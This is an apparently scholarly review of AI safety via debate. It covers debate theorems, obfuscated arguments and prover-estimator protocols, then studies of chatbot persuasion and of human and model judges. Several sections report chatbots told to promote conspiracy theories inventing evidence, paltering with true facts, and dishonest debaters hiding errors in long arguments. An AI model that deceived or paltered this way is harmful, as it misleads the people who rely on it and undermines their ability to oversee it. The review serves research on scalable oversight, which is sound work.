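| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge did four additions and tested one number, without counting all the primes. If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count each time the range was split, and Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. The judge avoids more work as the range grows, since twenty halvings are enough to narrow a million numbers down to one.

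The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power and perfect play. It also assumes a good deal about the judge:

- The judge makes no mistakes, either in the arithmetic along the way or in the check at the end.
- Nothing except the content of the statements affects the verdict, so a charming debater gains nothing.
- One exposed falsehood decides the debate, even if the loser made other points that the judge found moving.
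- When a debater reveals a piece of evidence, the judge sees the real thing. Two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

Irving and colleagues offered the result only as an analogy for debates with human judges. They worried that these judges might decide based on what they already believed.

"AI safety via debate" also reports one small experiment, now mainly of historical interest. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, an honest one arguing for the correct digit and a liar arguing for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the classifier named the correct digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images, where a win meant beating all nine possible lies.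 With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 per cent for random pixels and 85.2 per cent for debate. Much of the improvement came from making the liar name a false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the six-pixel games. Neither program could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested misleading selection but not false statements.

### Errors that nobody can find

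In the prime count, Bob needs unlimited computing power because he must know the true counts to pick the half where Alice has lied. People have limited powers, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which they argued about physics problems before human judges. The researchers kept revising the rules to stop particular tricks. Some dishonest debaters, for instance, made vague statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The researchers responded with a rule that lets an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made, which does not know how the debate has gone since.

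Even after the revisions, a dishonest debater could often give an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides might know that the conclusion was wrong without knowing which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest case uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but not which one. If he could pick out the false statement in every round, as the ranges narrow, he would end up with the factor itself, which no known method can find in a reasonable time. So he has to guess. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to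 a range where Alice's statement is true, and she wins. The chance that he guesses right in all of the first twenty rounds is one in 10²⁰.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular argument would cause trouble in practice, because Bob might persuade the judge that factors are very hard to find and that his failure to find one means little. They had no such answer to the obfuscated arguments about physics, which debaters could construct by a general recipe. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, asserts it, builds on it, and repeats. If a wrong answer rests on ten independent claims of this kind, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, but neither the debater nor her opponent knows which are false.

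The judge then sees a long argument that one debater calls sound and the other says must contain an error somewhere. An honest debater with a long, correct argument can face the same complaint from a dishonest opponent. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be right in the honest argument and almost certainly in the dishonest one too.

Bob could win the prime count only if a false total implied a false count in at least one half and he could say which half. In an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion still needs a false step, but Bob can no longer find it. The conjecture that lies are harder to make than to refute does not account for a debater who knows that an opponent is wrong but cannot show where. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power.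 That may exclude a lot, because experts are often justified in being 90 per cent sure of something when they could not, in a reasonable time, write down an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing out every step

A debate protocol can avoid the problem by banning claims whose supporting detail isn't written out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads through it and points to a bad step if there is one, and the judge examines only that step. Alice can no longer just say that an entire range contains no factor of RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a check of every candidate and would never finish.

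Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. In their example, a model drafts a contract and a person judges a few sentences instead of the whole document. The person still has to judge those sentences correctly. The proofs treat human judgement as an oracle that returns an answer to any question, and one version allows the answers to vary at random.

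The drawback of this protocol is that it can require very long arguments. An AI system may reach a conclusion in a few steps that no person could follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could judge may be too long for the system to produce. For example, a model that has studied ten thousand cracked piers might recognise a harmless crack at once but need many books' worth of argument to justify this to the city's official from first principles.

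If debaters can write out every step, the judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, names one step that does not follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. A pointer to one of a million steps takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and the result and inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. For a trillion steps, the total is 43 bits.

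The same trick works for every question that debate can decide under the 2018 theorem. The agents first hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out the judge's calculation for Bob to check. The number of bits the judge reads, called the query complexity, grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, and it cannot grow more slowly if the answer depends on every part of the question. But the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power among their open problems. Query complexity also doesn't measure how hard it is to judge what is read.

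### Making the liar find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) allows large claims again but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, the judge decides a claim directly, and Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she has its direction right. She also gains points along the way if she correctly predicts how Bob's new probabilities will conflict with his earlier ones.

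In the debate over RSA-2048, Bob can now say that the number is almost certainly not prime and that each of the ten ranges has a 10 per cent chance of containing the factor. To score well, Alice would have to name a range where his estimate is badly wrong, but she knows no more than Bob about where the factor is. The range she picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate for it is off by 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates in the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Bob now benefits from nobody being able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's can always produce probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth.

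An honest Alice has a harder time, because a dishonest Bob can take a little off every probability. If her argument depends on a hundred steps, he can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is nearly right, and treat them as independent. The whole argument then has only a 37 per cent chance of being true. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if errors in the supporting claims, each with probability at most *ε*, change the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. In the hundred-step argument, one wrong step is enough to overturn the conclusion, so *ρ* is 100.

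If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three other researchers found and fixed, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected definition of stability.

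The guarantee also holds only on average, so a well-trained Alice answers nearly all questions of a given kind correctly but may be wrong about a particular one. And it applies to a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then adapts to it. Training for this game is harder than training for one in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both of these limits for the same class of stable arguments. Alice breaks up her claim as before and answers each part. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he draws one part at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

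Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it, and Alice claims that two-thirds do. If most in fact don't, she has wrongly counted at least a quarter of her supporting papers, so her opponent, Bob, has at least a one in four chance of exposing an error by checking one of them at random. If she claims instead that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single wrongly counted paper would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can win without checking them by showing that her argument is so sensitive to a single error.

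Bob's chance of catching a lie falls with each added round. With three rounds of this kind it may be as low as 1 in 64, so the designers have to repeat the debate. About 300 repetitions would expose a false claim with 99 per cent probability, whereas checking everything would mean judging 99³, or nearly a million, claims. An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject a claim. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to asking people for judgements, without examining how they reach them, can do substantially better on these problems.

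Bob now inspects at random, instead of refuting Alice as he did in 2018, and he doesn't need to know where she has lied. This works because the rules exclude arguments that a single hidden error could overturn. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove Bob from the process. They object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that in a given setting lying may not be harder than refuting a lie. In one of their protocols, a single system proves to the judge that a calculation is correct, and the judge spot-checks a few of the human judgements that went into it. This works if the result would survive a change in a small fraction of those judgements, a condition closely related to stability. However, Li and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues have to fix the calculation in advance, whereas debaters can divide up a claim during the debate.

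The value of these repairs depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them changed. That advice is sensible for a review of drug trials but harder to follow for a bridge, which is safe only if the pier, the bearings and the riverbed are all sound. Engineers can make the case for its safety more stable by having several people inspect each part, but the bridge still needs every part. Mathematical proofs also depend on every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply versions that a computer can check. Barnes and Christiano believed in 2020 that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough to verify through debate, and none of the later theorems shows otherwise.

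### The better argument as an equilibrium

Habermas's participants are willing to let the better argument move them, but AI debaters do not need to be. Alice would say there are seven primes as readily as six, and if training has worked, she says six only because seven would lose. In AI debate, the force of the better argument comes from an equilibrium in which, given the rules and the judge, neither agent can do better than to argue for what is true. If this equilibrium holds, the debaters' insincerity does no harm, and the verdict tracks validity because the same agent would have lost with the false answer.

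A person who is disposed to listen to reasons keeps that disposition from one conversation to the next. An equilibrium, by contrast, depends on the whole arrangement, so changing one part can destroy it even if the agents' goals stay the same. For example, if Alice becomes much more capable than Bob, she may do better by lying. The judge's standards also determine which answer wins. If the judge is certain that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13, the winning count of the primes up to 100 is 26 instead of 25.

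## Do language models persuade better when they argue for the truth?

A judge who believes that 91 is prime will side with any debater who agrees with her. How often such errors reward a false answer depends partly on how people respond in the simpler case where a single AI system argues for one conclusion unopposed. The truth advantage is how much easier it is to persuade someone of a true claim than of a false one, with equal skill and effort. We might expect such an advantage because true claims usually have more evidence behind them, and because hearers may notice when a story doesn't fit what they already know. But a liar can invent exactly the evidence that would convince, which an honest speaker can't do.

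Language models make the truth advantage easier to measure, because researchers can have the same model argue for a claim to some people and against it to others.

### The same theory argued both ways

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory's truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for either side. Participants sent it four or five messages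 on average, then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so a chatbot arguing against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100, for the chatbots that mostly followed their instructions.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
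|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2 | Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 | GPT-4o with orders to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it, with or without its usual safeguards. The small differences could easily be due to chance. At 95 per cent confidence, any advantage for the truth was at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. Among the three newer models, Claude was more effective when it argued for the theories and Gemini when it argued against them, but on average the three shifted belief by about 20 points in either direction.

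Participants also rated the misleading chatbot more highly. In the first experiment, they scored its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. This may be because it supported a theory they already half believed, so it had less need to contradict them. However, a pooled analysis in the same paper reports higher ratings for the debunking chatbot, which conflicts with these results and with the paper's abstract. People who trusted AI more moved further toward the chatbot's position, whether it was promoting the theory or debunking it.

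None of the experiments had a control group. If people tend to give a slightly lower rating the second time they answer, the debunking figures are a little too high and the others a little too low, so the difference between them is off by twice the size of that drop. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier work, in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. Part of that work is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by three members of the same team, Costello, Pennycook and Rand. It found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the effect was still there two months later.

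*Science* later attached a warning to the 2024 paper it had published. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The team deposited corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in one experiment and 1,346 in the other. With these data, the reduction is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The 2026 experiments used different participants, so the errors do not affect their data.

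### Where the truth did better

The averages don't show how many people changed their minds completely. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The promoting chatbot made many people slightly more suspicious, while the debunking chatbot led a smaller number to give up the theory altogether. This is an advantage for the truth, but it would be of limited help to a judge who has to pick a side, because someone who starts near 50 needs only a small push to choose wrongly.

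False beliefs were also easy to undo. The researchers told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot had probably misled them, and a second chatbot then used the transcript to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth, participants who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the first one survived. This is what one would expect if scrutiny favours the truth, but it helped the second chatbot that the researchers had already told its listeners who had been lying, which nobody can tell the judge of a debate.

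The clearest asymmetry was in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in favour by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini raised it by less.

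The asymmetry was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved toward the chatbot's position, so it can't come from changes in belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that may be false because it can damage their reputation. A judge who had to publish her reasons might be similarly careful, but the experiment used posts that nobody would see and involved no verdicts.

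### A truth advantage that depends on the speaker

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and stayed about as good at debunking them. One reason is that in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for it, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as the ordinary version's.

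GPT-5.2, also tested in the fourth experiment, behaved this way without being told to be accurate. When the researchers asked it to argue for the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it did argue for the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations and argued against it in 62.5 per cent. Its listeners' belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

These results do amount to a truth advantage in practice, but it comes from what the model will and won't say. The listeners were no better at resisting falsehoods than in the other experiments. The advantage therefore disappears with a model that will lie, as Claude, Gemini and Grok all did.

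A chatbot can also mislead people with accurate claims. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. They call the technique paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could truthfully report that the American navy secretly sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in 1950, without mentioning that the white trails behind aircraft are condensed water. Someone who checked each claim would find no error, because the fault is in what the chatbot left out. A listener can't easily notice that a fact is missing if she has never heard of it.

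### More claims, less accuracy

Researchers can check the claims chatbots make about political questions, even though most of these questions can't be marked true or false the way a conspiracy theory can. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, is the largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive. Its 76,977 British participants had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers compared models of very different sizes, tried eight persuasion strategies in the prompts, and trained some models further to make them more persuasive.

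Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power, according to Vargiu and Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). But size was not the main influence, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), and with the right training very small models became as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. The most effective strategy was to tell the model to provide information.

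Hackenburg and colleagues therefore counted the 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations and compared the average number under each prompt with the attitudes that participants reported afterwards. Comparing individual conversations would have been less informative, because participants who are open to persuasion may ask more questions and so draw out more claims. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so such differences between participants should average out. The prompts could still have differed in tone or in other ways that affect persuasion.

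The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Investor.bg's *AI bots have become frighteningly good at political propaganda*, a Bulgarian-language account of a Bloomberg column, reports that when researchers asked for facts and information, models such as GPT-4o made about 25 claims in ten minutes, and the accuracy of one OpenAI model fell from 78 to 62 per cent. At 62 per cent accuracy, nine or ten of 25 claims would be wrong.

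False claims are not necessarily more persuasive than true ones, according to an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain. David Rand, who worked on the study, said much the same in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of accurate ones. If so, persuasiveness and inaccuracy rise together because both result from making more claims.

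In experiments on real elections, chatbots made inaccurate claims even without permission to invent them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), had chatbots argue for candidates in three countries. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The chatbots argued mainly with facts and evidence, but some of these were wrong, and chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. According to Nature Asia (2025), this happened despite explicit instructions to remain truthful. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its false claims about conspiracy theories to a few per cent, but the effect of such an instruction is limited by the model's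 knowledge of the subject.

### Debating champions against chatbots

Quantity also seems to explain why chatbots now persuade people better than experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants gave their views on a British policy question before and after a conversation with a person or an AI system, without being told which. The AI systems moved them about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. By the same measure, randomly chosen laypeople moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters 8.3.

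The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. No individual in any group did better than the AI average. Of the participants who began on the other side of the question, 48 per cent ended up agreeing with the AI. When the persuader was human, the figure was between 24 and 34 per cent, depending on the group.

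Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Normally the AI answered in less than a second with 294 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

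The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this explains the restriction's effect. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of the claims from the effects of speed and length, since all three changed at once. But the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, so adding words without adding claims probably doesn't make a persuader more effective.

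The fourth experiment measured what people did with money, which makes it less likely that participants in such experiments only report what they think the researchers want to hear. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

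In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring for elections, but less so for AI debate, where the judge gives her verdict as soon as the arguing stops.

All these experiments relied on volunteers, nearly all of them paid, who read messages from a stranger for a few minutes. This makes the results harder to apply to voters, who may stop reading after one message, but it matters less for AI debate, where the judge has also agreed to read to the end. A more important limit is that the participants had nothing to gain from being right. People who earn money for correct answers, or who will have to live with the decision, might be harder to mislead.

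### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two papers of December 2025, Argyle measured them against Habermas's "unforced force of the better argument". The finding that information persuades seems at first to support Habermas, since people mostly did not yield to flattery or a moving story. Among the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments, those who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening were no more effective than those who relied on facts. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) changed GPT-4's approach to debunking conspiracy theories in eight ways, with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. Costello and colleagues take such results to mean that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a large amount of relevant evidence.

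But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which we wouldn't expect if people responded to the evidence itself. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with the share of claims that were wrong (0.05), and people felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims. The total number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent, although a comparison across thirteen groups is weak evidence on its own. The experiments on conspiracy theories point the same way, since Claude promoted the theories at least as well as Gemini did with less than half the proportion of false claims.

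The two interpretations are closer than they look. Suppose a chatbot tells the official in charge of the cracked bridge that three inspections since spring have found the crack unchanged. If this is true, it is a good reason to think the bridge is safe, and she is right to give it weight. She gives it the same weight if the chatbot made the inspections up, and there is still nothing wrong with her reasoning, because she is responding to what would be evidence if it were true. People who reason like this are sensitive to reasons in the way Habermas's premise requires, but this only helps them reach the truth if what they hear is true, and the experiments show that they can't judge that during a conversation.

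Even this may be too generous. Hackenburg and colleagues mention several explanations of why more claims persuade better, but their data don't show which is right. Each claim may add a little to the case, as it should. More claims may also make it likelier that one of them appeals to the particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the individual reasons. An official who did this would find 37 weak arguments about the bridge as persuasive as 37 good ones.

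Paltering is a further problem because it misleads people with true facts. A listener who hears ten true facts that make a government look suspicious should ask who selected them and what a different selection would look like. Some of GPT-4o's listeners evidently didn't ask this, or didn't ask it enough.

The evidence therefore favours the less hopeful interpretation, at least for a listener who hears one side and can't check anything. Bad reasons persuade people nearly as easily as good ones if a fluent speaker provides enough of them. The strongest evidence on the other side is that listeners gave up false beliefs but kept true ones when a second chatbot went through the claims one by one. They could do this without getting better at spotting lies, but they needed another speaker to tell them which inspections had never happened, and a reason to believe that speaker over the first.

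## Do judges choose the correct side when two AI systems argue?

In a debate, unlike a one-sided conversation, the judge hears a second speaker, but she still has to work out which speaker is wrong. Researchers have tested whether judges choose the correct side. In most of the experiments below, the debaters were ordinary chatbots that researchers had instructed to argue for an answer but had not trained to win debates. In some of the earliest experiments, the debaters were people.

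### A text that only the debaters can read

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that judges who had not read the whole text were not helped by seeing human-written arguments for the right answer and a wrong one. The same team found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the text but the judges could not, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Replacing the AI systems with people, who were more skilled debaters, made debate work better and consultancy worse. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful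 Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among language models of varying persuasiveness. People who judged their debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent after consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with models as judges. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy on every task, but it clearly improved on the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

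Hiding the text mattered because a debater could then give the judge information that she lacked and could trust. The questions in Khan and colleagues' experiment were about science fiction stories several thousand words long. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate, in which a program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly. Suppose the question was whether the captain knew about the sabotage. One debater could quote the sentence in which he finds out, so the judge did not have to take either debater's word for it. The debaters could choose which evidence to show but could not fake it, as in the pixel games of 2018.

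Such experiments mainly show that debaters can find the relevant sentence. Model judges were right 92.5 per cent of the time when they could read the story themselves, and 76 per cent with only a debate. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate was no substitute for giving the judge the text. But people who supervise very capable AI systems will often have the whole file and still not understand it. The official in charge of the cracked bridge, for example, could read every page about the pier and still not know whether the crack will stop growing.

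Khan and colleagues found that debaters were rated higher when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and that this gap widened as the debaters became more persuasive. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of a speech and let another model, which had not seen the story, pick the most convincing. They gave each debater a separate rating for each side on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

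A consultant has no opponent to offset its skill. If it were persuasive enough that judges always believed it, they would be right half the time, because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer in half of its conversations. Consultancy is therefore easy to improve on, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They also let consultants choose which answer to defend, and judges found them equally convincing whether they chose the right answer or the wrong one. When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject an incorrect one.

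### Judges with strong prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, which they could already have firm opinions about, rather than on stories they hadn't read. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims true or false before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which argued either as a single consultant or as two debaters and could cite scientific sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

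| Judges | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 15.2 per cent for mainstream judges and 4.7 per cent for sceptical ones. These figures are the gaps between final scores after debate and after consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. Compared with their first answers, both groups gained about 7 points from debate, and about half of the 15-point gap arose because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. The gap for sceptical judges is not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that debate helped them more than consultancy did.

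Consultancy failed to raise accuracy even though the consultant was more persuasive when it was right. When it opposed a judge's first answer, it changed her mind in 75 per cent of sessions if it was right and 51 per cent if it was wrong. But the judges' first answers were right more often than wrong, so the consultant had more correct answers to argue against, and it corrected 62 mistakes while causing 71. People's verdicts can therefore get worse even when it is easier to persuade them of true claims than of false ones. Having an opponent limited the damage, as mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancies.

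Debate also made judges less overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence, as a fraction, and the result (1 if she was right, 0 if she was wrong). The score, where lower is better, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. But a judge who always said she was 50 per cent confident would score 0.25, so even after a debate, judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

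As a judge, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the human judges (69.8 per cent), and more accurate when the researchers told it to adopt the background and beliefs of a human participant (78.5 per cent). It is unclear how much the debates contributed to this accuracy, because GPT-4o may have learned many of the answers in training.

### People gained from debate, but most models did not

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked every judge for an answer before and after the debate to account for prior knowledge. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Roughly half of the 507 human participants began with a false belief about the subject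 in general. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and no participant judged more than one debate. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, but they knew far more about the subjects than the judges did.

The table shows how accurate people were. The last column gives *p*, the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, corrected for the number of tests. By convention, researchers call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

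| What the participants did | Correct before | Correct after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate on the question | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Read a debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

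The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is significant, but it may overstate the effect of debate. That group started unusually low, while all the others started near 50 per cent, so some of the gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. A significant gain with debate and no gain with consultancy also do not prove that debate is better. The two groups finished 9 points apart, which could easily be due to chance, since they had only about 90 and 80 members, judging from the percentages. However, accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

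Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, some participants read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. These participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues argue for transfer because participants who answered the question they had read about did nearly the same, at 57.6 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data fit full transfer and no transfer about equally well. They also stress that judges who were less confident beforehand gained more, but that difference was about 4 points and was not significant either.

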